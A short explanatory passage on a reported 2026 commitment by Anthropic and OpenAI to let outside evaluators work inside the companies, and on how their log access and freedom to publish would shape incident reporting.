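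In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). These evaluators could see incidents soon after they happen and would not have to rely entirely on a developer's later account. How much they can find and report will depend largely on whether they can search the logs freely and publish without the company's approval. If other developers don't admit evaluators on the same terms, Anthropic and OpenAI may have even longer records of reported incidents compared with the rest of the industry.
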